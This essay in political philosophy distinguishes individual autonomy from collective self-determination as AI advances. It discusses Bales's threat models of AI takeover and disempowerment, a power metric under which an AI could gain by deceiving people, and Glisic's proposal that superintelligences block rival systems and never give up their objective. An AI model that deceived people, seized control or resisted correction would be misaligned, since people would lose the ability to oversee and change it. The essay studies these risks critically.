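# Individual autonomy and collective self-determination as separate goals for the transition to advanced AI

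## What the two goals are and how they come apart

Individual autonomy and collective self-determination are two different things people may want to protect when they say humans should stay in control as artificial intelligence (AI) overtakes them. Individual autonomy is a person's ability to form their own aims and live by them, free from others' control. Collective self-determination is a group's ability to decide and revise together the rules and direction of its common life. Political thinkers have argued for two centuries about how the two relate. Advanced AI raises a new issue in that argument because AI systems may come to do most of the work, and make many of the decisions, through which people now run their own lives and their societies.

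A daughter whose parents expect her to take over their restaurant exercises autonomy when she thinks about it for a year and decides to train as a nurse, even if she later regrets it. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2003, revised 2025), describes autonomy as the capacity to be one's own person and live by reasons and motives that do not come from manipulation. Freedom in the everyday sense concerns whether anything stops a person from acting, while autonomy also concerns where the wish to act came from. If a recruiter had played on the daughter's fears for months with false stories about the restaurant trade, nobody would have stopped her from choosing, but the choice would have been less her own.

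Philosophers disagree about how to tell which wishes are a person's own. The most influential test, from Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, is whether people want to have the desires they act on, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains. By this test, a smoker who wishes he did not crave cigarettes has no autonomy over his smoking. Critics object that outside influence may have produced that wish too. The dispute matters somewhat in practice because an AI system that talks with someone every day could shape what they want without forbidding them anything.

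Collective self-determination also occurs in everyday cases, such as when a town votes to close its main street to cars, sees the shops lose trade, and votes two years later to reopen it. The residents decided something that none of them could have decided alone, and they kept the power to change their minds. A resident who voted with the losing side both times still runs her own life as before, including her job, friendships and religion. Altman and Wellman (2009) hold that a legitimate state's right to self-determination is collective in this sense, because it can't be reduced to rights that citizens hold individually.

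For a civilisation, the same ability amounts to steering, which means setting the overall direction and being able to change it later. Deciding whether a town should depend on cars is steering, but choosing which car to buy is not, however many models are on sale.

### Constant on ancient and modern liberty

The classic statement of the contrast is *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*, a lecture the Swiss-French writer and politician Benjamin Constant gave in Paris in 1819. Constant had lived through the French Revolution and traced many of its evils to a confusion between two kinds of liberty.

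For the citizens of the ancient republics, liberty was a direct share in ruling. They met in the public square to decide on war and peace, vote on laws and call their magistrates to account. They thought this was compatible with the individual's complete subjection to the community. Constant describes the ancient citizen as "almost always sovereign in public affairs" but "a slave in all his private relations". In Sparta, he reports, the musician Terpander could not add a string to his lyre without offending the magistrates, and a young husband could not freely visit his bride. In Rome, the censors kept watch over family life.

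Constant argued that modern people understand liberty mainly as personal independence. They want to be safe from arbitrary arrest and free to speak, choose their work, use their property, travel and worship as they see fit. He also included in modern liberty some influence on government through elections or petitions, but he thought this influence so slight that the modern citizen is sovereign only in appearance.

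Constant explained the change mostly by circumstances. In a large country one person's vote hardly counts, whereas even the most obscure Spartan citizen had real power. The end of slavery took away the leisure that ancient politics depended on, since 20,000 Athenians could spend their days in debate only because slaves did the work. Commerce then filled people's time and made them fond of independence. A modern person who sacrifices private liberty for a share in rule therefore gives up more than an ancient citizen did and gets less in return. Constant thought Athens supported this explanation, because it traded more than the other Greek republics and its citizens had more private freedom as a result. Even there, the citizens could vote a man into exile.

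Advanced AI would change some of these circumstances but not others. If machines did the work, everyone could have the leisure that slavery gave the Athenians. But AI would not make societies smaller, and one person among eight billion has even less influence than one person had in the France of 1819.

Constant thought modern people should keep their political liberty as well as their private liberty. In the ancient republics, he thought, citizens were so intent on their share of power that they undervalued individual rights, whereas modern citizens may be so absorbed in their own affairs that they surrender their share of power too easily. Their rulers will gladly take it and promise them happiness in return. He gave two reasons to refuse. The first was that nothing guarantees private enjoyments without political liberty, so a contented citizen who gives it up is like a man who doesn't care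 that his house stands on sand because he lives on the first floor. The second was that people have more to aim at than happiness, and taking part in public decisions develops their minds and characters. If there were ever a guardian whom everyone could trust completely, people would have less need for a guarantee, but they would lose just as much self-development by giving up their share of power.

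Constant's practical answer was representative government, which he compared to a rich man hiring a steward to run an estate he has no time to manage himself. A prudent owner stays informed, watches the steward and can dismiss him. Constant thought a nation should treat its representatives the same way and keep the right to take back powers they abuse. He concluded that modern societies must learn to combine the two liberties.

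Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969) distinguishes negative liberty, the area within which nobody interferes with a person, from positive liberty, which concerns who or what is the source of control. Berlin pointed out that the two can vary independently, since a liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects a wide area of personal freedom and a democracy might take a good deal of it away. His distinction does not quite match the one between individual autonomy and collective self-determination, because positive liberty starts from one person's wish to be his own master, which is close to individual autonomy, and extends to a nation's wish to rule itself. In a 1962 television interview, available on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page, he put the source of authority "in me – or in us". He also said that he saw no way of reconciling his two views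 of freedom, a more pessimistic view than Constant's.

### Three kinds of human disempowerment

Constant and Berlin had human rulers in mind. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales asks what humans would lose if AI systems seized power and distinguishes three losses that the word "disempowerment" covers.

**Domination** is subjection to another's illegitimate power. One party has power over another when it can get the other to do what they would not otherwise do. Such power can be harmless. A good basketball coach, for example, decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for their benefit. Power without that sort of legitimacy is domination, and republican theorists of freedom hold that this is true even if nobody ever uses it. Bales focuses on cases in which AI systems do use it. Domination threatens individual autonomy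 most directly, because someone else decides how a person acts. It can also threaten collective self-determination if the dominated people are the voters or ministers who decide for a group.

**Incapacitation** is the loss of the power to build a good day-to-day life, with food, shelter, friends and something meaningful to do. It also undermines individual autonomy, but it can happen without anyone giving orders. An AI system that took the land and energy people need to live would incapacitate them even if it otherwise ignored them.

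**Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. It threatens collective self-determination. Bales counts humanity as disenfranchised to the extent that *humans* lack this influence, and he says explicitly that humans could have it through the whims of a single human dictator. A world under such a dictator has therefore avoided disenfranchisement, even though nobody else in it has a say. Some human influence is necessary for collective self-determination, but it falls far short of people deciding together. Bales recognises this difference, remarking that a cruel dictator's loss of control is not the same sort of event as the loss of democratic control.

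Bales argues that AI gaining power would not necessarily cause any of these losses. When one party gains power *over* others, those others lose power, but a party can gain power *to* achieve things without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich while her patients gain health. The standard argument that AI systems will seek power is about this second kind, because it rests on the usefulness of money, energy and technology for almost any goal. It therefore doesn't directly imply that humans will lose power.

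Two longer arguments survive. The first is that AI systems might take power over humans to use their labour or to prevent them from switching the systems off. The second is that AI systems might acquire so many resources that humans go short. In both arguments, the size of the loss depends heavily on whether the systems have what Bales, following other researchers, calls broadly-scoped goals, which extend over long periods and large scales. He contrasts a stock-trading system built to make as much money as possible, at any time and by any means, with one built to advise on a particular trade within the next minute, which has little reason to seek control of civilisation.

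The argument from labour and threat also assumes that the systems are strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to benefit from human labour or be threatened by human resistance, and that force serves them better than trade. Bales doubts that force would so easily be the better option, given how much even the winner can lose in a war. He concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment, that the existing case for expecting such empowerment is speculative, and that the question remains unsettled.

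This conclusion is about AI systems that actively seek power. Bales notes that many systems with modest goals might together disenfranchise or incapacitate people without any of them aiming to, but he sets this possibility aside because it needs its own paper. He also sets aside the possibility that a group of humans might use AI to seize power. His doubts about radical takeover therefore offer no particular reassurance about either possibility.

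### Four combinations and five futures

A person can be free or unfree whether or not humans steer civilisation, so the two goals allow four combinations. In the table, "free" means having individual autonomy. "Humans steer" means that one or more humans can set civilisation's direction and change it, which is the weak sense that Bales's definition suggests.

| | Humans steer | Humans do not steer |
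|---|---|---|
| **Individuals are free** | People live under secure rights, and their governments together set and revise the limits on AI. | **Custodian case:** a benevolent AI secures everyone's personal freedom but makes the large decisions itself. **Drift case:** each person is free, but competition sets civilisation's course and no one can change it. |
| **Individuals are not free** | **Ruler case:** one person, a small group or an unchecked majority directs civilisation, and individuals are not free. | An AI system with unlimited aims takes most resources and controls the humans it still has a use for. |

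Both goals come in degrees, so real societies would fall between the cells. Three questions help distinguish the futures: who decides, what they decide about, and whether anyone can reverse the decision.

The top left cell could be a world where governments have agreed by treaty that AI systems may run factories and diagnose illness but may not command armies. People choose what work to do, if any. Ten years later, voters in most countries want AI judges for small disputes, and their governments amend the treaty to allow them. A later generation can repeal the amendment. Individuals decide about their own lives, citizens and their delegates decide about the common rules, and both kinds of decision can be changed. This is roughly Constant's combination of the two liberties, applied to the world instead of a single nation.

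The bottom right cell is its opposite, and it is the future many people picture when they hear of an AI takeover. An AI system decides everything, including whether a family has enough to eat, and no human can undo what it does. Because both goals fail in this cell, it helps little in choosing between them. Bales's doubts apply most directly to this future, because it requires a system with vast aims and the means to carry them out.

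In the custodian case, a resident chooses where to live, whom to marry and what to believe, and can criticise the AI in public without fear. The AI enforces her rights more reliably than any court did. It also decides whether humans will settle other planets, which technologies anyone may develop and how large the population will grow. It may be wise and may consult people, but only it can change these decisions. People can therefore make and revise decisions about their own lives, but not about the direction of civilisation.

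A custodian differs from an ordinary delegate because nobody can dismiss it. If people could, the AI would be a steward in Constant's sense, and humanity would still direct events through it. The closest human parallel to a custodian is Berlin's liberal-minded despot. Bales describes a milder arrangement, in which AI systems build a civilisation across the galaxy but leave Earth to its inhabitants, perhaps out of slight concern for them or perhaps because humans have weapons that would make conquest not worth attempting. People in this arrangement have no say in what happens on the largest scale, but they still govern Earth together, which people under a custodian do not.

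The custodian's wards may not be free at all. A republican would say that they are subject to a power they cannot check, and would move the case to the bottom row. Manipulation is another reason for doubt. If the AI quietly shapes people's wishes to fit what it has already planned, they may meet no obstacle and still lack autonomy. The case tests the value of steering only if we assume that the AI leaves people's minds alone.

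In the drift case, no human or AI rules. A firm replaces its staff with AI systems because its rivals have done so. A government hands its planning, and then much of its defence, to AI because slower states are falling behind. People still work where they can, shop, speak and vote, so everyone makes some small decisions, but nobody decides the overall outcome. Most people might prefer a slower pace or a different outcome, but no firm or country holds back, because any that did so alone would lose ground to the rest.

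A family can cancel a subscription and a company can change its supplier, but people have no similar way to change society's overall course, because no one is in charge of it whom they could petition or overthrow. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, describe how a society might reach this point. The outcome falls in the same cell as the custodian case but would need a different remedy. A custodian could in principle hand the large decisions back. In the drift case no one holds those decisions, so people would first have to build a way to make them together.

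Suppose a head of government, or the founder of an AI company, commands loyal AI systems that do the work of soldiers, police and officials. This ruler decides what the economy produces, which cities grow, where people live and what they may read. Only the ruler can drop a plan that disappoints, and can do so the next day. Human influence over civilisation, in Bales's sense of the term, is fully intact in this future, but one person holds all of it.

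In a second version of the case, an unchecked majority rules, as in Constant's Sparta. Every citizen has a vote, and the voters may regulate anyone's marriage or music. The group determines its common life at the expense of whoever is outvoted, though a later vote can reverse an earlier one if opponents still dare to speak. Under a single ruler, people don't decide together at all. Humans are in control in both versions, but only majority rule has any claim to be collective self-determination, so anyone who wants "humanity" to keep control must still say which humans should share in it.

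## How discussions of human agency run the two goals together

People who write about AI often use "agency", "autonomy" and "control" for both goals, sometimes in a single sentence. Siddarth and Nabben, in *What Tech Futurists Get Wrong About Human Autonomy*, point out that philosophers have long treated autonomy as a value for individuals, while anti-colonial movements have used the word to demand national independence and the return of land. A patient who refuses an operation and a colony that expels its governor both exercise autonomy, but the patient decides for herself, while the colony's decision also binds the people who wanted the governor to stay.

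### Three slips

Siddarth, a political economist, and Nabben, who studies decentralised technology, examine the hopes people have for blockchain, a way of keeping shared digital records that no single party controls. Its enthusiasts promise "both individual and collective agency". Anyone may join or leave, so it can look as if the participants govern themselves as a group. Siddarth and Nabben object that people easily confuse decentralisation with democratic decision-making, although one doesn't necessarily foster the other. In practice, a say over the rules often requires tokens or computing power that most people can't afford. Even if everyone could afford them, participants would solve a common problem only where each had a private incentive to help.

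People don't collectively control their future just because each of them is free, and the mistake here is to infer that they do. If every family around a lake decides for itself how many fish to catch, the lake may have no fish left in five years, even though nobody decided to empty it.

People also make the opposite inference, that each person must be free because the group governs itself. A newly independent country may ban a minority's language from its schools, leaving the minority's families with less control over their children's education than they had before independence. The wish to keep AI under human control can conceal the same inference. Siddarth and Nabben observe that people who fear a catastrophe from AI naturally want a few organisations to keep tight, top-down control of it. If that succeeded, humans would be in charge of AI, but people outside those organisations might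 still be unable to live as they chose. In the ruler case, most people are unfree even though humanity avoids what Bales calls disenfranchisement.

A third confusion comes from the word "we". Siddarth and Nabben, describing the dream of a superhuman AI, write with some irony that "of course we would choose" the near-perfect decision maker over ourselves. This could mean that billions of people each pick an AI assistant, which each of them could later cancel alone, or that an electorate votes to hand over the government, which only a majority could win back.

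The meaning of "we" can change partway through an argument. Suppose someone argues that we choose which AI products to use, so we are choosing AI's place in society and can change it if we don't like it. They start by using "we" for each customer and end by using it for a public that can act together, without explaining how the customers became such a public. The distinction is easy to lose because both kinds of choice affect society, and the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment by Jan Kulveit and colleagues counts both voting and consumer choice as human influence.

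### When Autonomy Breaks

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that humanity could lose something essential because of AI even if AI physically harms no one. He imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of human tasks on its own, and assumes it acts in humanity's best interests. People hand it more and more decisions, sometimes because they are tired and sometimes because it decides better than they do. They lose the skills they stop practising, and institutions come to prefer the AI's faster judgement and resist human decisions. Eventually, people can either obey the AI or insist on deciding for themselves and live worse as a result.

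Krook defines autonomy in individual terms, as a person's capacity to determine the course of their own life, with their own motivations and without external control. He writes that its loss "constitutes an existential risk to humanity", because people who live under another's control are like slaves. To show that comfort could not make up for this, he recalls the American slaveholders who claimed that the people they enslaved were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy.

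Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "humanity" means. If it means all human beings, the conclusion follows from three premises, all of which Krook holds: nearly everyone would lose autonomy, they could not get it back, and no benefit could compensate them. But the argument is then about billions of individual losses, and it gives no reason to care whether humans steer civilisation.

If "humanity" means a group that governs itself, the argument has a gap. Krook seems to want this meaning too. In one paragraph he writes of "control of our society" slipping away and of AI assistants that control "our lives". People can control a society only together, but each person has their own life to control.

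An argument that moves from individual autonomy to collective self-determination needs the premise that people cannot direct their society together unless most of them run their own lives. Krook comes close to this premise when he writes that citizens without autonomy are incapable of voting freely. His claim is convincing if they let the AI decide how they vote, which is one of the decisions he imagines people giving up, because a million voters who all follow the same adviser add nothing to the adviser's judgement. It is less convincing for other decisions on his list, such as what to have for dinner, since someone who lets an AI plan her meals might have more time to study a referendum.

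Krook could reply that decision-making is a general skill, so a person who never uses it at home won't have it at the polling station. That may be true, but the studies of students he cites measure something narrower. In one, 23.1% of students reported using ChatGPT to draft assignments and homework. Another linked this kind of reliance to procrastination, memory loss and lower academic performance. Neither result shows whether the students became worse at judging a policy or a candidate.

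Even with the missing premise, that people need autonomy in order to steer, it follows only that people who lose their autonomy also lose the ability to steer. They could still keep their autonomy and lose the ability to steer, as they do in the drift case. Teaching everyone to think for themselves again would therefore address Krook's worry about individuals without giving them any way to act together.

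Krook compares the future he fears to a conservatorship, in which a judge finds that someone can't manage their own affairs and appoints a guardian to decide for them. Britney Spears spent 13 years under one, with her father as guardian. Krook imagines an AGI doing the same to "the entire human race". The comparison captures what each person would lose, but it misses a collective loss. When one person is under a guardian, other people still write the law, appoint the guardian and can end the arrangement. If everyone is under a guardian, no human is left to do any of this, even if the guardian lets them all make their own personal choices.

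One of Krook's smaller examples also separates the two goals. A self-driving car won't drive its owner to a best friend's birthday party because rain has made the roads dangerous. The owner would lose the same choice if the town had voted to keep private cars off the road in storms, but the townspeople would have made that rule together, and the owner could campaign to repeal it.

### Written rules for AI models

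AI companies now publish documents describing how their models should behave, and an ambiguity in one can affect what a model does for millions of people. Anthropic writes in the introduction to *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that the people creating powerful AI models can help them "embody the best in humanity". This hope is about the models' character, but a model could embody the best in humanity and still make all the large decisions itself, so good character alone would not secure collective self-determination.

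Protecting both goals takes two kinds of rule. Suppose a patient asks an AI model to help her write a letter refusing surgery, and an official asks it to help him cancel an election. A rule to respect users' decisions protects the patient's autonomy, but if it were the only rule, the model would also help the official, because he too is a user who has made a decision. Protecting the voters requires a separate rule against undermining the ways people govern themselves. That second rule alone would not stop the model from trying to talk the patient into surgery.

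Precise wording matters even more when other AI models check whether a model follows its rules. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models against documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Anthropic's earlier 2023 constitution. They divided the documents into 118 statements, had a model write test questions, and kept 20 questions for each statement. Another model then judged whether each answer complied with the statement. When the companies' own models did the judging, Anthropic's model complied in about 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%.

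Some of the failures came from the wording of the rules. Under one OpenAI statement, models should try to prevent imminent harm but offer only disclaimers and generic advice. The judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could have saved the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges followed the statement's narrow language and missed its spirit.

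A statement that models should "support human agency" would probably cause the opposite problem by permitting too much. If a worried user asked whether AI will take away human freedom, a model might answer that she decides how much she uses AI, so humanity will choose its own future. The model would be inferring collective self-determination from personal choice, but a judge with only that statement to go by would have no reason to mark the answer down.

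### A mathematical measure of human power

Designers might avoid ambiguous wording by giving an AI a mathematical definition of human power as its goal, such as the one Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Their AI tries to increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have, without trying to find out what they want.

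The calculation begins with one person. A goal is any condition of the world that the person might want, such as being in a particular room. For each possible goal *g*, the AI estimates the probability *V*(*g*) that the person would reach it if they tried, allowing for human error and for what other people are likely to do. The person's power, *W*, is

*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ

where Σ means adding up over all the possible goals. The unit is the bit, which is one reliable yes-or-no choice. Someone who can choose with certainty among eight outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham set the exponent ζ above 1, and suggest 2, so that reliable options count for more than gambles.

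For each person, the AI calculates 2^(−ξ*W*), where *W* is the person's power in bits, and it tries to keep the sum of these numbers small. A person with little power adds a large number to the sum. If the AI instead maximized the total number of bits, it could do so by giving a few people enormous power. ξ sets how much protection the least powerful people get. At ξ = 1, taking away one person's last yes-or-no choice always raises the sum by more than the AI could lower it by giving another person more power, provided that the other person already had at least one such choice. The AI also counts future power, but gives it somewhat less weight than present power.

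In a small simulation, a robot shared a grid with one simulated person who could not get past a locked door. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is a good result for individual autonomy, but with only one person on the grid, there were no collective decisions to make.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from a list of axioms. They call one of these axioms "Individualism". It makes the score for all humans at a given moment depend only on each person's individual power. The combined score is

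*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*W*)

where Σ now means adding up over people. A goal that people can reach only jointly still counts a little, because each person has some chance of seeing it happen. But the AI averages over everything the other people might want, so it treats their agreement largely as luck.

In a constructed example, four neighbours each have 3 bits of private choice and no shared choice. Four founders each have 2 bits of private choice and share one 4-bit choice among sixteen constitutions. Simple addition gives both groups 12 bits, although only the founders decide anything together. The last column gives the combined score *P* with ξ = 1 and ζ = 2.

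| | Private choice | Shared choice | Simple total | Score *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 3 bits each | none | 12 bits | 1 bit |
| Founders who must agree unanimously | 2 bits each | 4 bits | 12 bits | about 0 bits |
| Founders who draw one ballot at random | 2 bits each | 4 bits | 12 bits | about 0.5 bits |

In the unanimous version, the founders keep their present constitution, which is one of the sixteen, unless all four vote for the same alternative. A founder who wants an alternative gets it only if the other three want it too. If every constitution is equally likely to be a founder's favourite, the chance of that is 1 in 4,096, so the shared choice adds almost nothing to any founder's power. If the founders draw one ballot at random, each has about a 30% chance of getting their favourite, which adds about half a bit to each founder's power. Under either rule, an AI that followed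 the measure would prefer people to live like the neighbours. The founders would score higher if the AI expected them to talk first and reach agreement, so the result depends partly on how the AI models human behaviour.

The measure can even count against voting. Heitzig and Potham show that an outcome a person can't affect adds nothing to their power if it is fixed and lowers their power if it is random. In a referendum between two options in a country of millions, where the AI considers either result equally likely, one vote makes almost no difference, so the referendum contributes about log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit to each voter's power. If the AI settled the question itself in advance, the contribution would be 0, so on that decision alone it would have a reason to act as a custodian. The effects of the vote on people's later choices might outweigh this reason, but the formula assigns no value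 to the voters making the decision themselves.

Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could instead measure the power of groups to reach collective goals and base the combined score on that. This would count the founders' ability to choose a constitution. But it would not by itself distinguish them from the neighbours, because the members of each group can jointly bring about 4,096 combinations of outcomes, or 12 bits. The measure would also have to single out goals that concern common rules, and the AI would then need to know which matters people have reason to decide together.

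Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to help with collective decisions by providing information and moderating conflicts, but they present this as an intuition. One of their worked examples is worrying because the AI can gain by deceiving people. In it, two people each choose whether to cooperate or hold back. If both cooperate, each has a 75% chance of success. If only one cooperates, that person has a one in three chance and the other is certain to succeed. If both hold back, each has a one in six chance. Each person therefore does best to cooperate only when they expect the other to hold back, so if both have correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other holds back. The AI can get a higher score by making each of them falsely believe that the other will hold back. Both then cooperate, which raises one person's chance from one in three to 75% and lowers the other's from certainty to 75%.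 The combined score rises because the measure favours the weaker person. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this possibility and suggest adding a penalty for such deception.

### Why the merged usage is often reasonable

In ordinary politics, what helps or harms one of the two goals often does the same to the other. A government that jails its critics takes away their personal freedom and deprives voters of what the critics would have told them. When a country lets women travel and own property without a guardian's permission, women can organise more easily, and once they can vote they can defend those rights. The anarchist writer Hakim Bey, whom Siddarth and Nabben quote, wrote in 1991 that the group's movement seems to enhance the individual's autonomy, while the group's effectiveness seems to depend on the individual's freedom.

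A dictatorship usually denies its people both individual autonomy and collective self-determination, so someone who says it denies them agency has little need to specify which they mean. Using one word for both also reminds listeners that free speech and fair courts serve both goals. Constant made a related point when he called political liberty the guarantee of private liberty.

But this defence relies on institutions that connect the two goals, such as a press that informs voters and elections in which they can remove a government that abuses their rights. Advanced AI could weaken those connections, as in the custodian case. Asked in a survey whether they were free to run their own lives, people there might give the same answers before and after they lost the power to dismiss the AI.

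## The view that individual freedom under secure law is enough

People who think individual freedom is enough argue that no individual steers civilisation today, but many people live freely because the law protects them. A florist in Montevideo, for example, has no say in which technologies American laboratories invent or how fast China builds power stations, and her vote, one of more than two million in Uruguay, has probably never decided an election. Yet she chooses her own work, friends and religion, and if someone takes her shop she can go to court to get it back. On this view, people could also live freely among AI systems far stronger than they are, provided that their rights and property were secure. Both the custodian case and the drift case could then be good futures, because the florist could keep her freedom and she does not steer civilisation now.

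### The argument from legal order

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2025, in reply to Kulveit's (2025) post summarising the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. He compared humanity with the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats lost influence as a class, but individual aristocrats were not necessarily worse off, and most other people gained. He argued that AI systems could likewise pursue their own goals and become more powerful than humans without making individual humans worse off. Barnett also thinks that the agency of AI systems may matter morally.

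Ian Turner, another participant, asked what humans could offer in trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that people can own more than their labour. Retirees live comfortably on savings, investments and state support, and humans could live the same way on land, businesses and shares. On safety, he pointed out that any individual could already do little to stop everyone else if they decided to kill her and take her belongings. Most people don't live in fear of this, because society enforces laws against murder and theft. Barnett thinks laws could protect humans from AI systems in a similar way.

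The comparison with a lone individual is the most useful part of the argument because it shows that people can be safe without being strong. The aristocracy is a less reassuring precedent. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper on gradual disempowerment, observes that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Barnett could accept this, since a duke who never owned a factory could still live well. But the duke also needed the people who gained power to leave him his estate, and in Russia the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land.

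### Hanson on law and values

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument earlier, in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. He expected them to want a place where their skills were in demand, good products were cheap, and theft and violence were kept in check. They would not look for short, stupid or sickly neighbours, or study how the locals answered surveys about values. Retirees would care less about demand for their skills, but just as much about good, cheap products and protection from crime.

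Hanson applies the same reasoning to robots, a word he uses for AI in general. In his view, people should want robots to be productive and law-abiding as long as robots are not vastly more capable than people. Once they are, humans will be like retirees and will mostly need robots to respect their property. He expects humans to prosper for a long time if robots keep the peace with them under the same law that robots use among themselves. Humans' savings would then buy "a comfortable if not central place for humans to watch it all in wonder".

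Hanson disagreed with most of the experts at a workshop, who thought it very important that future robots have the right values. He argues that a robot with strange desires does little harm if it satisfies them mainly by trading. His approach also has the practical advantage that people can write the law without first agreeing on which values are right. But Hanson accepts that humanity would be like a retiree in a foreign country, who usually has no say in its future. He does mention the danger that immigrants admitted to a democracy in large numbers might vote to overturn the law under which existing residents prosper, and robots with votes could do the same.

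### Nozick's framework for utopia

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick built a political ideal around the kind of choice Hanson's retiree makes when picking one country from many. He argued that people differ too much for any single way of life to be best for all of them, so utopia should be a framework within which people form communities, try them out and leave the ones they dislike. A community may ban private property or require daily prayer, as long as its members are free to go.

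Nozick also doubted that anyone could design the best community in advance. He preferred what he called filtering, in which people try many arrangements and abandon the ones that fail. On this view, a good future doesn't require a shared plan, because humanity could discover better ways to live without one.

The framework still needs someone to stop communities from attacking each other and to make sure people can leave. Nozick gave this job to a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. In a world with stronger AI systems, that state would probably have to rely on AI. The right to leave helps only those who have somewhere to go. In Nozick's model, communities compete for members because of what each member contributes, so a person whose work nobody needs would have to rely on savings or kindness to join one.

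Some decisions also affect every community. Two villages can have different rules about alcohol, but if one builds an AI system that escapes its control, the other's ban on such systems will not protect it.

### Personal superintelligence

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a company's version of this view in *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025. He wants everyone to have a personal superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human abilities, to help them pursue their own goals. He contrasts this with a plan he attributes to others in the industry, to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work while humanity lives "on a dole of its output". Barnett's retirees would live partly on such a dole, so he and Zuckerberg disagree about how people should live, but both trust individuals to choose for themselves.

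Zuckerberg calls it an open question what "we" will direct superintelligence towards, and answers that each person should direct their own. He defends this by claiming that people pursuing their individual aspirations is "how we have always made progress". This account leaves out sewers, vaccination campaigns and public schools, which governments organised for whole populations.

Meta had a commercial interest in the message. Gerut (2025) reported in *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg laid out his AI vision that outperformed Q2 expectations* that the company announced quarterly results the same day and its shares soared. Zuckerberg predicts that people's main computers will be devices such as glasses, which can see and hear what their owner does all day. Meta sells such glasses and earns most of its money from advertising. An assistant that knows its owner deeply could help her reach her goals, but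 an advertiser would pay to change those goals, which would threaten her autonomy even if she never noticed.

Users would also depend on Meta's decisions about what to release. Meta could take away an assistant that runs on its servers, but not a model that people have downloaded and run themselves. Zuckerberg wrote that safety concerns would require care about which models Meta publishes for others to run and modify. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, read this as a sign that Meta might retreat from its earlier openness. The caution may be sensible, but it leaves Meta to decide how much power people get.

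### Freedom as a superintelligence's only objective

In *Freedom Is All We Need*, Leo Glisic proposes building individual freedom into the AI itself. Every superintelligence would aim to make each person feel as free as possible. People would periodically report how free they felt and divide 100 points among the things they valued. The AI would turn the answers into scores between 0 and 1 and try to raise the total, adjusted for population size. Older people's scores would count for more, up to a certain age. The AI would not be allowed to harm anyone or lie to raise the total. Glisic expects the result to resemble Nozick's framework, with smaller communities of people who share values and can move easily.

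Glisic has a strategic reason for wanting a single objective. A superintelligence with bad aims but no rivals could wait centuries until it was almost certain to defeat humanity, whereas one that feared rivals would act sooner. He would therefore give superintelligences with the chosen objective the power to stop anyone from creating one with a different objective. Even if the chosen objective turned out to be wrong, he argues, humanity would have gained time. He accepts that people would get only "one shot" at choosing it.

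Under this plan, people could change their values, move their points and report feeling less free when something went wrong. Glisic suggests limiting how quickly people can move their points and perhaps letting a supermajority override the limit. But all of this only changes the information the AI receives. Suppose that after 50 years most people want everyone's score to count equally, whatever their age. They would have to change the AI's objective. Glisic assumes that an AI would not want to rewrite its own objective, so it would always have a reason not to give up its power. If people built a new AI with equal weights, the existing ones would stop it. The AI might notice that people felt less free and offer them something else to make up for it, which would raise the total without giving them what they asked for.

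One commenter objected that one person's freedom to bring about a future conflicts with another's freedom to prevent it. Glisic replied that the AI might fulfil 70% of each person's values at first, then 75%, then 80%. Such compromises are possible when people want different things for themselves. They are harder to find when people disagree about whether to leave Mars untouched, because if anyone settles there, the people who wanted it untouched have lost. The AI would choose whichever answer fulfilled people's values more in total, and no one could appeal the decision.

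### What would bind a superintelligence to the law

Turner asked Barnett whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitats. They couldn't, and humans facing superintelligence might be in the same position. Hanson answered similar doubts in 2009 in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He pointed out that a majority could rob today's retirees, but it would first have to organise, which is difficult. Once it had robbed one small group it could more easily rob another, so everyone would fear being next. Retirees would also hear about the plan early, and many people would take their side. Hanson sees no more reason for robots to exterminate humans than for people to exterminate retirees, as long as robots remain part of ordinary society and gain power gradually and lawfully.

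Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to argue that the law should give AI systems a reason to keep the peace. Under today's law, a company owns its AI and may switch it off or reprogram it. Humans and an AI with different goals therefore each do best by attacking first, even though both would be better off at peace. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue, both sides would gain from billions of small trades that a war would end. Fines could also deter an AI that owned money. Salib and Goldstein say that these rights would not solve every problem, and their main argument assumes that humans still have something worth buying.

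Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, tries to do without that assumption in *The case for AI property rights*. He notes that Alaska's property is worth about $1 trillion, and that the other 49 states could change the constitution, take it and win any war that followed. He thinks they leave it alone mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, and people would stop working and investing. He argues that AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave humans alone, even humans who did no work.

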